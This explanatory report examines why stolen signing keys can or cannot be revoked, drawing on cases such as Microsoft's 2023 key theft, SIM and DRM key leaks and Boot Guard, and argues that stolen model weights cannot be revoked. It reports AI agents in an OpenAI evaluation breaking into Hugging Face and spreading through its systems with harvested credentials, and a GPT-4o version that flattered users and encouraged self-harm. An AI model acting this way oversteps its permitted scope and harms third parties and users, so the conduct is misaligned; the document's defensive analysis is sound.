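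When someone signs in to Microsoft's email service, an identity system issues a signed token that names the user, and the mail server checks the signature before opening the mailbox. A thief with the private signing key can create a token for any user without knowing a password. Microsoft ran both the identity system and the mail servers, so it could have stopped accepting the 2016 key at any time.

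Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. It had automated key rotation for its business customers, but staff still changed keys by hand, and infrequently, in the older system for consumer accounts. In 2021 the manual process was linked to a major cloud outage, and Microsoft stopped rotating consumer keys altogether. It intended to automate that system too, but had not done so by 2023. It also had no automatic alert to tell staff that a key was getting old.

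The decision is easier to understand because rotation can cause an outage. If a server doesn't yet have the new public key, it rejects genuine tokens and locks users out. Customers complain about an outage immediately, whereas the risk from an old key stays invisible until someone steals it. Browser makers faced a similar choice over hard-fail and also chose to avoid disruption. Still, by 2023 the key was about seven years old, well past the limit Barker and Barker suggest. The Board concluded that completing the automation, continuing manual rotation or setting up an alert would have made the key invalid by 2023.

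A second error made the theft far more damaging. The stolen key was meant only for consumer accounts, but the servers for business email also accepted it. Microsoft had begun publishing its consumer and business keys in one place in 2018, according to its *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023). Each application then had to check both the signature and whether the key was the right kind for the account. Microsoft's software library checked only the signature, but the developers of the mail system, which switched to the shared list in 2022, assumed that it checked both. The signature was correct and the key was on the list *L*(*t*), but it should never have been on the list for business mailboxes. The group could therefore open essentially any account on Microsoft's hosted email service.

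#### Making the key useless

The State Department noticed the intrusion on 15 June and contacted Microsoft the next day. Microsoft first assumed that the hackers had stolen genuine tokens or passwords, and took until 26 June to establish that they were forging tokens. The repair then took about a week.

Cybersecurity Dive published Microsoft's dates for the steps. On 26 June Microsoft's webmail stopped renewing a type of token that the hackers had been using. On 27 June it began rejecting tokens signed with the stolen key. Microsoft finished replacing the key on 29 June and blocked further use of the old one on 3 July. The Board says Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June, but it also says Microsoft discovered only on 26 June that the hackers were using the key, so Microsoft's dates seem more likely.

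Microsoft had to take several steps because removing a key from the main list does not immediately end all the access gained with it. Other Microsoft systems had stored data derived from the key, and Microsoft had to clear that data. A design flaw also let the hackers exchange one access token for a new one, so they might have kept renewing tokens they already had if Microsoft had blocked only new forgeries.

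Once the key was invalid, investigators could attribute every new attempt to use it to the hackers, because no Microsoft system was signing with it any more. Microsoft could also find the victims by searching its existing logs for business email access signed with a consumer key, since no genuine system used one for that.

Microsoft also replaced keys that it had no evidence anyone had stolen. It revoked every consumer signing key that had been active before the incident and issued new ones from the better-protected system it used for business keys, according to Microsoft's *Analysis of Storm-0558 techniques for unauthorized email access* (2023). The Board adds that Microsoft rotated other business keys. This was a sensible precaution, since Microsoft did not know how the thieves had obtained the stolen key.

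#### What remains unknown

When the Board finished its review in March 2024, Microsoft still did not know how or when the theft had happened. The company had drawn up 46 hypotheses, including an insider and a quantum computer powerful enough to break the encryption.

In September 2023 Microsoft offered an explanation of how the hackers got the key. It said that a signing system crashed in April 2021 and automatically saved a copy of its memory, which included the key. Staff then moved that file to a less protected network, where the hackers later took over an engineer's account. In March 2024 Microsoft corrected this account, saying it had never found such a file containing the key. It still thought that the key had probably left the secure system through an operational error and that the hackers had reached it through the engineer's account, but it no longer had logs that could confirm this.

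Microsoft did not know how the thieves had stolen the key, so it is harder to be confident in the repair. A thief who can still use the same route can steal the new key too. Microsoft pointed out that the hackers had switched to other techniques after losing the key, which suggested that they had no other working key. That is good evidence about the weeks after the repair. Microsoft also believed that its newer storage had closed the likely routes, but this is weaker evidence because the actual route was unknown. The Board considered it unresolved whether the thieves had also taken other keys.

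#### Rebuilding the system

The Board recommended that cloud companies rotate keys automatically and often, for example every month, and keep them in isolated hardware. It also recommended separate keys for separate customers, so that one theft could not expose them all. Another of its proposals would make a stolen signing key much less useful even before anyone noticed the theft. The company records each token it issues in a database, and its servers check that record as well as the signature. If *I*(*t*) is the set of tokens on record at time *t*, the rule becomes

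accept at time *t* if and only if Verify(*K*, *m*, *s*) = true, *K* ∈ *L*(*t*) and *m* ∈ *I*(*t*)

A forged token passes the first two conditions but fails the third, unless the thief can also write to the database. DigiNotar's emergency rule of September 2011 relied on the same idea. After hackers attacked it in 2009, Google rebuilt its login system around such records as far as possible. The Board acknowledges that the method doesn't work for outside services that rely on a cloud company's logins.

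Microsoft announced the Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security programme, in November 2023. One of its objectives is to store signing keys in protected hardware and rotate them quickly and automatically. In November 2025, Microsoft described its progress on this objective as significant. It reported that it had moved about 95% of the virtual machines that sign tokens for its business login system to Confidential Compute, a service that protects data in memory while it is in use. It also reported that a standard library checked more than 94% of the business login tokens used within Microsoft, which reduces the chance that another team will forget a check. Microsoft reported high coverage for database checks on its most critical tokens as well.

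By the summer of 2026, three of the programme's objectives had reached their targets, three were close and twelve had made significant progress, according to Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026). These objectives cover security across the whole company, and signing keys are only a small part of that. Even so, Microsoft needed about a week to make the stolen key useless but was still working on the wider reforms three years later.

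#### Who did the work

Microsoft has not published the cost of the recovery, and other organizations did much of the work. According to the Board, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre spent the first two days of its investigation collecting victims' devices, because Microsoft's early advice suggested that the hackers were stealing tokens from them. The US Commerce Department collected all the affected users' devices and temporarily stopped using their mailboxes. The FBI contacted the owners of affected accounts itself after learning that some had dismissed Microsoft's warnings as spam.

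Many victims also could not tell what the hackers had read. The State Department detected the intrusion only because it paid for a premium service that logged access to individual emails. Microsoft later turned on the same logging for other victims, but it could not supply earlier records because it had not collected them. The hackers had downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, and rotating the key did not recover them.

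### Hugging Face: many small secrets

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent evaluator. They used a malicious dataset to run code on one of Hugging Face's machines, then collected credentials for its cloud services and computing clusters and spread to other internal systems over a weekend.

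Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), before it knew whose agents were responsible. By then it had revoked and replaced the credentials and tokens it knew were affected, and had started replacing other secrets as a precaution. It had also fixed the flaws that let the agents in and rebuilt the compromised machines. It had detected the attack earlier that week, so the first replacements took a few days at most.

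Hugging Face could move quickly partly because it had a log of what the agents had done. It used AI models to go through the log's more than 17,000 events and identify the credentials the agents had touched, and estimated that this took hours instead of days. DigiNotar had no comparable log that it could trust. Hugging Face's wider rotation was still worthwhile, because a log may miss something and replacing one more secret usually takes little work.

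Analyzing the log was also risky because it contained references to stolen credentials. Hugging Face first tried AI models hosted by other companies, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also avoided sending the credentials to anyone else.

Hugging Face left some of the work to users, advising them to replace their access tokens, which programs use to log in to an account, and to review recent activity. A user who replaces a token has to update every program that contains the old one, or those programs will stop working. The company did not give a cost for the recovery or a completion date for the wider rotation. It had found no evidence that the agents had tampered with public models or datasets. But the agents had gained access to some internal datasets, and the company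 was still checking whether these included data from customers or partners.

### The four recoveries compared

The direct costs in the table exclude the time that customers and governments spent on their own repairs.

| Case | What was replaced | How long it took | Direct cost | Harm that repair could not undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar, 2011 | Nearly all of its certificates, and the authority itself | About two months from the government's withdrawal of trust | No known total; the company went bankrupt | Interception of Google traffic from about 300,000 Internet addresses, mostly in Iran |
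| RSA SecurID, 2011 | Tokens, for customers who asked | 82 days from disclosure to the general offer; EMC then expected to finish most of the work by the end of 2011 | $66.3 million charge, plus earlier costs; EMC later released part of its reserve | Any access gained with cloned tokens before their replacement |
| Microsoft, 2023 | All active consumer signing keys and some business keys | About a week after Microsoft identified the forgery; wider security reforms continued in 2026 | Not published | Theft of email, including about 60,000 State Department messages |
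| Hugging Face, 2026 | Affected credentials and tokens, then other secrets as a precaution | A few days for the first group; no published end date for the rest | Not published | Access to some internal datasets |

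## Which stolen keys cannot be made harmless?

Microsoft could make its stolen signing key useless because its own servers checked every login. But some stolen keys stay useful to the thief whatever their owner does. Whether a stolen key can be made harmless depends on whether using it requires a verifier that someone can still update, and whether the thing it protects has already left the owner's control.

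### Recorded calls and stolen SIM keys

Anyone who has a recording of an encrypted phone call and the right key can decrypt the call on a private computer, and nobody can take the recording back.

In February 2015, The Intercept (2015) reported that British and American intelligence agencies had stolen the keys of mobile phone SIM cards in bulk. The report relied on secret documents, mostly from 2010, that the NSA whistleblower Edward Snowden had provided. The main company it named was Gemalto, which made about two billion SIM cards a year.

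Each SIM contains a secret key called Ki, and the phone company keeps a copy. When a phone connects, the network sends it a random number, RAND, and both sides compute

session key = *F*(Ki, RAND)

The phone and the network use the session key to encrypt the call. The network had sent RAND unencrypted because the two sides had no session key yet. An eavesdropper can record RAND and the encrypted call but can't decrypt the call without Ki. Someone with the recording who obtains Ki, even years later, can compute the session key and decrypt the call.

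SIM makers sent phone companies the keys in large files, often by email and sometimes without encryption. The British agency GCHQ searched the email of people likely to handle those files. In one two-week trial it went through the accounts of 130 people and collected nearly 8,000 keys matched to particular phones. By June 2010 it had 300,000 keys for phones in Somalia.

Six days after the report, Gemalto (2015) replied that an attack had "probably happened" but had reached only its office networks, which stored no SIM keys, so a massive theft was impossible. It added that, according to the documents, only 38 of 1,719 key exchanges came from SIM makers, and that it had never supplied the Somali phone company. Security researchers called the reply overly optimistic, according to Windows Central's *Gemalto denies 'massive theft' of SIM card encryption keys*. Six days is a short time to rule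 out a five-year-old intrusion by two intelligence agencies. The dispute is mainly about which company lost the keys, which makes no difference to a phone user in Somalia whose key was stolen.

Gemalto also argued that the stolen keys would have had limited use, because most SIMs in the targeted countries were prepaid cards that lasted three to six months. Replacing a card protects later calls, but the old key still decrypts any call recorded while the card was in use. Christopher Soghoian of the American Civil Liberties Union told The Intercept that key theft was "like a time machine", because agencies could record everyone's calls first and choose their targets later.

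Gemalto's claim that 3G and 4G cards were safe looks doubtful. Arkko, Norrman and Preuß Mattsson write in *RFC 9678*, an Internet standard published in March 2025, that phone networks have used the same basic method of agreeing keys since 3G. They warn that someone with a SIM's long-term key can decrypt 5G traffic recorded earlier, listen to later traffic, and impersonate the phone or the network. Some phone companies use their own secret version of *F*, which makes this harder, but a well-resourced agency might steal that too.

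### Forward secrecy

Forward secrecy means that past messages stay safe even if the long-term key is stolen later. The idea is more than 30 years old, and *A Modern View on Forward Security* (Boyd and Gellert, 2019) attributes its growing importance to attackers who can store traffic on a massive scale. The usual method is to create a temporary key for each conversation and destroy it afterwards. The long-term key must not help anyone reconstruct the temporary one.

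Diffie–Hellman key exchange makes this possible. Suppose Alice and Bob agree publicly on the numbers 23 and 5:

1. Alice picks a secret number, 7. She computes 5⁷, divides by 23 and sends Bob the remainder, 17.
2. Bob picks a secret number, 3. He computes 5³, divides by 23 and sends Alice the remainder, 10.
3. Alice computes 10⁷ and Bob computes 17³. After dividing by 23, both have the remainder 14, because both have in effect computed 5²¹.

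An eavesdropper sees 23, 5, 17 and 10, but never 14. With numbers this small, anyone could find the secrets by trying every possibility. Real systems use numbers so large that no known method can find the secrets on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time.

Alice and Bob still need long-term keys, because otherwise an impostor could send a number in Bob's name. *Realistic, Strong and Provable Key Exchange Security* (Garratt, 2018) gives an example in which Alice and Bob each sign the number they send, together with both names. When the conversation ends, they delete 7, 3 and 14. A thief who copies Alice's signing key a year later can forge her signature, but the key contains no information about the 7, so the recorded conversation stays unreadable.

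Forward secrecy therefore makes the theft of a long-term key easier to repair, because the key only proves identity and its owner can revoke it. This works only if both sides destroy the temporary keys and anything from which someone could recompute them, as Arkko and colleagues require.

Web browsers and sites such as Google already had forward secrecy in 2015, but phone networks did not. Arkko and colleagues' standard adds it to a method of connecting to 5G networks. The phone and the network carry out a Diffie–Hellman exchange and mix the result into the session key. The phone does the extra calculation, so nobody needs a new SIM. The extension is optional and protects a connection only if both sides support it. It came ten years after the public learned of the thefts, and it does not protect calls that the agencies had already recorded.

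### Post-compromise security

Messages sent after a theft are harder to protect. A thief with Bob's long-term key can do every calculation that Bob can, so Alice may be unable to tell whether she has reached the real Bob. *On post-compromise security* (Cohn-Gordon, Cremers and Garratt, 2016) showed that she can sometimes still be protected. It defines a system as having post-compromise security if Alice still has some guarantee about her communication with Bob after an attacker has obtained his secrets. Garratt describes two situations in which this is possible.

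In one, the attacker could use Bob's key for a while but never copied it, perhaps because Bob kept it in a hardware security module like DigiNotar's. Security can return once the attacker loses access, but not with the simple exchange above. The attacker could have made the module sign a number the attacker chose, saved the signature, and used it months later to impersonate Bob. To prevent this, Alice can send a new random number each time and require Bob to include it in what he signs.

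In the other situation the attacker has copied the key itself. Alice and Bob then need a second secret that keeps changing. Let *s*ₙ be the secret they share after *n* exchanges, and let *d* be the result of their next Diffie–Hellman exchange (14 in the example). They compute

*s*ₙ₊₁ = *H*(*s*ₙ, *d*)

where *H* scrambles its inputs, and they delete the old secret. Suppose a thief copies everything on Bob's phone after the fifth exchange, including *s*₅. If the thief only listens to the sixth, the thief sees 17 and 10 but can't compute *d*, and so can't compute *s*₆ or any later secret. Alice and Bob have shut the thief out without ever knowing about the theft. The Signal protocol, which WhatsApp uses to encrypt messages, also keeps updating its keys in this way.

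*Bridging Theory and Practice* (2026), a catalogue of formal definitions for software that checks security protocols, expresses the property as a condition on the order of events. Suppose a conversation heals at time *k*, Alice sends a message at a later time *i*, and the attacker learns the key to that message. The system has post-compromise security if this can happen only when

there is a new compromise at some time *l*, with *l* > *k*

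In other words, the attacker has to break in again.

Healing takes time, and the messages sent in the meantime stay exposed. In *How fast do you heal?*, Blazy, Boureanu and colleagues therefore classify systems by how many messages an attacker can read before the channel recovers. A thief who intercepts every exchange between Alice and Bob can prevent healing altogether by carrying out a separate exchange with each of them. Similarly, the 5G extension stops someone with a stolen SIM key who only listens, but not someone who gets between the phone and the network each time. The extension is still useful because active interception takes more resources and is easier to detect, especially on a large scale.

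Rotating keys does not guarantee the property either. TextSecure, Signal's predecessor, also rotated its keys, but Garratt notes that some of its convenience features let a thief use the long-term key alone to impersonate a user.

### Discs already sold

A conversation can become secure again after a key theft because both sides keep sending each other new numbers, but a film on a disc never changes after the factory presses it.

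The Advanced Access Content System (AACS) encrypts films on Blu-ray discs. Every player contains a set of secret device keys, and every disc contains a table of numbers called a Media Key Block in the system's specification (AACS LA, *Advanced Access Content System*, 2019). The player combines its device keys with the table to compute a key it needs to decrypt the film.

If someone extracts a player's keys and publishes them, the organisation that runs AACS can change the table on new discs so that the leaked device keys no longer lead to the right result, while those of other players still do. This is stronger than revoking a web certificate, because a browser can ignore a revocation list, but a pirate's software can't use the leaked keys to compute the right key for a new disc. If the leaked keys came from a program on a computer, its maker can send honest users an update with new keys.

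Discs already in people's homes still have the old table, so the leaked keys will always open them. *AACS Updated, Broken Again*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, points out that the value of revocation therefore depends on how quickly it follows each leak.

Even immediate revocation may achieve little. Suppose attackers extract a new player's keys every four weeks, and AACS blocks each set on all discs pressed afterwards. A film released at a random moment then stays protected until the next leak, which is two weeks on average, or about 8% of a six-month sales period. Princeton CITP's *AACS* (2007) made a similar comparison. It expected that breaking another player would take weeks, while a disc's commercial life would last months, and called this bad news for AACS.

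### The HDCP master key

AACS can at least block one player's keys without affecting the others. High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP) derived every device's keys from a single master key, which someone posted anonymously on the Internet in September 2010.

HDCP encrypts video on the cable between a player and a television, and lets each check that the other is a licensed device. Every device has a public key and a private key, and only the central authority could compute the private key, because doing so required the master key. Princeton CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak* explains that two devices exchange public keys, and each combines the other's public key with its own private key. Both calculations produce the same secret.

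A small example shows why. Suppose the master key is a table with the rows (2, 3) and (3, 5), the player's public key is (1, 0) and the television's is (1, 1). To make a private key, the authority multiplies each row of the table by the public key, number by number, and adds up the products. The player's private key is then (2, 3) and the television's is (5, 8). The player combines its private key with the television's public key in the same way and gets 2×1 + 3×1 = 5. The television combines its private key with the player's public key and gets 5×1 + 8×0 = 5. The two results always match because the table is symmetric, meaning that each row is the same as the corresponding column.

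Anyone with the table can watch two devices exchange (1, 0) and (1, 1) and work out the 5. They can also generate keys for an unlicensed device that every television will accept. If the authority blocks those keys, the maker of the device can generate more.

Someone could also have worked out the secret without a leak from the authority. Each private key reveals some sums of numbers in the table, so someone who collects enough private keys can solve for the whole table. Crosby and colleagues explained this in a 2001 paper, nine years before the master key appeared online.

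Changing the master key would have meant replacing equipment that people already owned. HDCP devices have keys embedded in their chips, according to Softpedia's *Intel Not Very Concerned About HDCP Copy Protection Crack*. A television with keys from a new master key could not establish a shared secret with a player that used the old one, so the authority would have had to replace both.

Intel, which developed HDCP, confirmed that the key was genuine but expected the system to remain effective. According to TechSpot, Intel told CNET that several hundred licensed companies would continue to use HDCP and that it could take legal action against devices that exploited the leak. Legal action is a reasonable defense against large manufacturers, which have to sell their products openly, but it offers little protection against individuals. Princeton CITP also expected little to change for consumers,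 because it thought HDCP mainly controlled who could make compatible equipment, which the law could still do after the encryption had failed.

### The PlayStation 3 signing key

Sony signed the software for its PlayStation 3 with a private key, and the console would run only software with a valid signature. A mistake in the signatures made it possible to calculate the key without breaking into Sony.

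The signing method, ECDSA, needs a new secret random number *k* for each signature. Let *d* be the private key and *h* a number computed from the message. The signature has two parts, *r*, which depends only on *k*, and

*s* = (*h* + *r* × *d*) / *k*

where all calculations use remainders after division by a fixed number, as in the Diffie–Hellman example. One signature leaves two unknowns, *k* and *d*. If the signer uses the same *k* for two messages, however, anyone can subtract one equation from the other and find

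*k* = (*h*₁ − *h*₂) / (*s*₁ − *s*₂)

and then

*d* = (*s*₁ × *k* − *h*₁) / *r*

Sony had apparently used one value of *k* for every signature, according to the cryptography blog ImperialViolet (2013). A group called fail0verflow noticed this and could then produce signatures that the console accepted. SiliconANGLE (2011) wrote that hackers could run anything they wanted on it.

Sony could release an update with a new key, but games already sold were signed with the old one, and customers expected them to keep working. A list of every genuine old game would solve that problem, much as DigiNotar's emergency list of genuine certificates did. A bigger difficulty was that some console owners wanted to run unapproved software and so had good reason to refuse the update, whereas people visiting an online shop want their browser to reject a stolen key. Updates also cannot change any part of the check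 that is permanently built into the console, so a complete repair would have required new consoles.

### Boot Guard: a fingerprint in the fuses

Intel's Boot Guard checks a computer's firmware, the software that runs before the operating system. The computer's manufacturer has a private key for signing firmware and permanently records a fingerprint of the matching public key in fuses in the chipset. When the computer starts, it checks the public key supplied with the firmware against this fingerprint. It then uses that key to verify the signature on a second key, and uses the second key to verify the signature on the first piece of firmware to run.

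In March 2023 attackers stole data from MSI, a Taiwanese computer maker. Help Net Security's *MSI's firmware, Intel Boot Guard private keys leaked* reports that a group called Money Message demanded $4 million and began publishing the data after, by the group's own account, MSI decided not to pay. The security company Binarly found Boot Guard private keys in the stolen data. Dark Reading's *Leak of Intel Boot Guard Keys Could Have Security Repercussions for Years* put the number of affected MSI products at 116, and Binarly's *Leaked MSI Source Code with Intel OEM Keys* (2023) later gave 166. Binarly concluded that the leak also affected devices from other companies, including Lenovo and Supermicro.

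An attacker with these keys can sign altered firmware that passes every Boot Guard check. MSI can generate a new key for future products, but computers already sold compare every key with the old fingerprint and would reject the new one. Their owners also can't block the stolen key, the way an employer could block a stolen RSA seed. Binarly wrote that revoking such keys can take years in some cases and be impossible by design in others. At the time, many devices still used keys from an earlier leak in September 2022.

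The attacker still has to get the altered firmware onto the computer. MSI advised its customers to download firmware only from its official website, and Binarly found no malicious code in the firmware published there. Careful users can therefore avoid some attacks even though the stolen key will work for the life of the machine.

### How much a new key can repair

The table puts the cases in order, starting with those in which a new key repairs the most.

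| Stolen key | Can someone still update the verifier? | Has the protected thing left the owner's control? | What a new key achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key behind a web certificate | Yes | No | Stops impersonation once browsers reject the old key |
| AACS player key, for new discs | Yes, by changing the table on each new disc | No | Protects new films until the next leak |
| PlayStation 3 signing key | Partly, if the console's user allows it | Yes, the consoles and games are in customers' homes | Protects updated consoles |
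| Boot Guard key | No, the fingerprint is permanent | No, the computer is still with its user | Protects new computers only |
| HDCP master key | No, the keys are in the chips | Yes, the equipment is in customers' homes | Protects new equipment that refuses to work with the old |
| AACS player key, for discs already sold | No verifier needed | Yes | Nothing |
| SIM key, for recorded calls | No verifier needed | Yes | Nothing |

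Boot Guard ranks above HDCP because the computer's user wants the check to work and can help keep attackers out, whereas an HDCP pirate already has the player, the cable and the film. In the last two rows, the thief needs only a key and a copy of the encrypted data, much as someone with stolen model weights needs only the file and a computer to run it. Forward secrecy could have protected the phone calls, but only if the networks had used it before anyone recorded the calls.

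## Why can stolen weights not be revoked?

Someone who copies a model's weights can run them without anyone's permission. Many researchers, and at least one AI developer, have concluded that the owner can't take the model back. They usually state this in a sentence or two, and mostly about open-weight models, whose developers have published the weights for anyone to download. Spelled out for a theft, the argument has four premises:

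1. A computer running the model does not check with any verifier.
2. The stolen file contains the model's abilities, rather than permission to use them.
3. When the owner releases a new model or corrects the old one, existing copies of the old file stay the same.
4. Copies are exact and cheap, and the owner can't count them.

If all this is true, the owner can't disable the copies remotely and can't be sure of finding and deleting them all.

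### Who makes the claim

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of general-purpose AI risks, has a separate entry for leaked models, which it says "cannot be decommissioned because the developer no longer has control". *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) adds that the developer also can't shut down AI systems that other people build from leaked weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly describes open-weight models as having "no undo button". In 2024 RAND described at least one leading model, and arguably two, as "irreversibly leaked".

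In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) accept that a developer can make a model much harder to get by no longer offering it, but they see "no reliable way" to stop people from using and sharing the copies they have. In the *gpt oss model card*, which describes two open-weight models, OpenAI acknowledged that after release it could no longer add protections or "revoke access". This admission is somewhat more credible because a developer would benefit from being able to promise the opposite.

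A thief may keep stolen weights secret, so there may be far fewer copies than if the developer had published them, and the thief doesn't get the developer's instructions for running the model. But the file works the same way on anyone's computer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that stolen weights would pose risks similar to those of published weights, potentially without any of the precautions that developers take when they publish a model.

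### Running a model is arithmetic

Consider a model with only two weights, 2 and 3. Given the input (1, 4), it multiplies each weight by the matching number and adds the results, which gives 2×1 + 3×4 = 14. A large language model does billions of such multiplications, with other operations in between, but it is still a calculation on the weights θ and the input *x*:

output = *f*(θ, *x*)

If the model picks at random among likely words, the computer running it supplies the random numbers.

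A browser accepts a signature only if the key is also on its list *L*(*t*), and revoking a key changes that list. The calculation above uses no list, so stolen weights can't be revoked this way. It doesn't depend on the date either, so the weights never expire and the exposure window has no end.

A copy of a model's weights can run without the developer's involvement. When Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines to investigate the July 2026 break-in, the model's developer could not have refused any of its requests. Hugging Face was using the model legitimately, but a stolen copy would run the same way.

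A thief can avoid a check that requires permission from the developer's server before each answer if the check is only in the software that runs the model, because the thief can use different software. Anyone with the weights, the architecture and the necessary technical background can write their own inference code, or change existing code to leave out the safety filters, according to *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). A check is harder to avoid if the weights themselves or the chips enforce it, but ordinary weights have no such check.

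A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can still refuse requests. Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026) write in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* that, for models trained on personal data, a provider can withdraw a service that answers queries but not weights it has shared.

### Abilities instead of permission

The key that hackers stole from Microsoft stopped working once Microsoft's servers rejected it. Stolen weights can't be revoked this way because they work without a server having to accept them. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write that the weight file of a leading model gives a thief "immediate, deployable capability". The thief can run the model, train it further and benefit from it without doing any more research.

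This applies only if the thief can read the file. If the weights are encrypted and the thief doesn't have the key, the file is unusable. The developer can keep it unusable by guarding the key, or by destroying that key and encrypting its own copy of the weights with a new one. But a computer normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so a thief who breaks into that computer may be able to copy them in readable form.

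Anyone who has the stolen weights can also train them further to make new models, and the owner would have to disable each one separately. Distrusting a root certificate authority disables every certificate under it, but a model made from stolen weights doesn't depend on the original file and would keep running even if the owner somehow disabled that file.

### Replacing the model

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's release of gpt-oss-120b, which the company could not have reversed. People were downloading that open-weight model from Hugging Face more than three million times a month.

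OpenAI could correct GPT-4o for everyone because everyone was using OpenAI's copy. People who have downloaded a model can choose whether to replace it with a corrected version, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers can't guarantee they will. A thief has even less reason to accept a correction that makes the model less useful to them. PlayStation owners had a similar reason to refuse Sony's updates.

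In the two-weight example, suppose the owner retrains the model and the weights become 2 and 5. For the input (1, 4), the owner's model now outputs 22, while the thief's copy still outputs 14. The stolen copy works as well as it did before, though it may be worth less if the new model is better.

### Copies the owner can't find

Copying a one-terabyte file over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes a little over two hours, and the copy is identical to the original. The file's size helps a developer spot the initial theft but is little help in detecting later copying, since the developer can't watch the thief's network.

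Suppose the file has spread to 100 computers. The owner has to delete every copy, because a single surviving copy is enough to replace all the others. With help from the police and hosting companies, the owner has a 99% chance of deleting each copy, independently of the others. The chance of deleting all 100 is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With 1,000 copies, it falls to about 0.004%.

Deleting only some of the copies can still help. Removing a model from sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face deters many casual misusers, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, although more determined people can look for a copy elsewhere. Some copies may be abroad, where the owner's courts have little power. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes the risks of released weights as spreading "internationally and irreversibly" and treats them as a shared problem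 for governments.

The premise about copies is weakest when the thief keeps only one or two, as a government might do to hide the theft. Someone could in principle seize or erase those, but the owner would first have to find them and could never be sure there were no others. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers struggle to track the spread of even published models, because people run them in many places with no central record. A model on a private machine need not send out any signal.

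An owner can revoke a stolen key without finding the copies. The DigiNotar emergency rule covered even false certificates that nobody had discovered. A developer can't do the equivalent for stolen weights and has to track down each copy.

### More like leaked source code than a stolen key

Stolen weights are like recorded encrypted phone calls in that they have left the owner's control and no one can block their use by updating a verifier. The owner of the weights is in an even worse position, because an eavesdropper needs both a recording and the right key, while someone with a readable weight file needs no key.

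Leaked source code is another close comparison. On 30 March 2026 Anthropic published an update to Claude Code, its programming tool, and accidentally included a file from which people could recover the original source code. Chaofan Shou, an intern at another company, posted more than 512,000 lines of it. Anthropic promptly withdrew the update, but people had already copied it more than 40,000 times, according to *Inside Claude Code*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. The security company Trend Micro reported that Anthropic also sent legal notices demanding the removal of copies on GitHub. Such notices can remove copies from public websites, but not from people's own computers.

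Anthropic said that the leak had exposed no customer data or credentials. If the update had contained a login key, Anthropic could have revoked it, and it would have stopped working in all 40,000 copies. Anthropic could not disable the copied code this way. However, Claude Code depends on a model that runs on Anthropic's servers and was not part of the leak. People who had the code still needed Anthropic's permission to use the model with it, whereas a thief who had the weights would not need permission.

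Stolen weights may also stay useful for longer than a recorded call. A decrypted call reveals only one conversation, much of which soon stops mattering, but a model can answer new questions, so the thief can use it for purposes nobody foresaw at the time of the theft.

### The thief still needs chips, software and staff

A thief needs chips to run stolen weights. If the weights take up two terabytes and each chip has 140 gigabytes of memory, the thief needs at least 15 chips just to hold them, and many more to serve a large number of users. In a short blog post, *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee argues that a country such as Russia couldn't compete with OpenAI by selling access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips and the economies of scale. This is a good reason to doubt that thieves would make money that way, but it is less reassuring about a government that wants the model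 for its own use. Banerjee sees more value in stealing an unreleased model that could speed up the thief's own AI research.

Software is usually a smaller obstacle. OpenAI lists several widely used programs that can run its open-weight models on rented chips or on a user's own. A closed model might have an unusual design that these programs don't support. The thief would then need engineers to work out the design and write new code, which might take considerable time.

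The need for chips, software and staff can slow a thief down or limit how much they use the model. But by default the model's owner controls none of these. Chip suppliers and governments may have more influence, but even if they restricted the thief's resources, the stolen file would still work on any suitable computer.

### Refusals in the stolen copy

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. This training changes the weights, so the refusals are part of the stolen copy, unlike any filters the developer runs separately on its servers. But anyone who holds the weights can retrain the model to remove the refusals. Google DeepMind (2025) cites how easily safeguards can be removed as a reason to protect weights from theft.

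### Many stolen keys keep working too

Owners often fail to revoke stolen keys, as they did after Heartbleed, so the contrast with weights may matter less in practice. More recently, GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding leaked passwords and keys, found that 64% of the secrets that were valid when it detected them in 2022 still worked four years later. For secrets detected in 2025, the figure was 77%. GitGuardian benefits if the problem looks large, but its figures fit what Zhang and colleagues found about certificates.

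Owners had replaced 23% of the leaked secrets from 2025 and only 36% of those from 2022, despite having had three more years to replace them. It seems that many owners who don't replace a leaked secret fairly soon never do. GitGuardian attributes this to fear of causing an outage, the same risk that had led Microsoft to stop rotating its consumer keys.

These owners haven't disabled their leaked secrets, but any of them could if they learned that a thief was exploiting one, as Hugging Face did within days. Better software can also make up for some of the neglect, for instance by replacing keys automatically. A developer whose weights were stolen would have no way to disable the copy, even if it detected the theft within an hour and had a well-rehearsed plan. The difference between keys and weights therefore matters most to careful owners. If an owner never notices a theft or never acts on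 it, a stolen key with no expiry date may remain usable for as long as stolen weights.

### What else the weights reveal

Weights can contain information about people. Brännvall and colleagues explain that large models have enough capacity to retain details of individual training records. They describe someone who withdraws consent and asks a company to erase their data after the company has released a model trained on it. The company could retrain the model without that person's data and offer only the new version, but any copy of the old weights, including a stolen one, would still contain whatever the model had retained.

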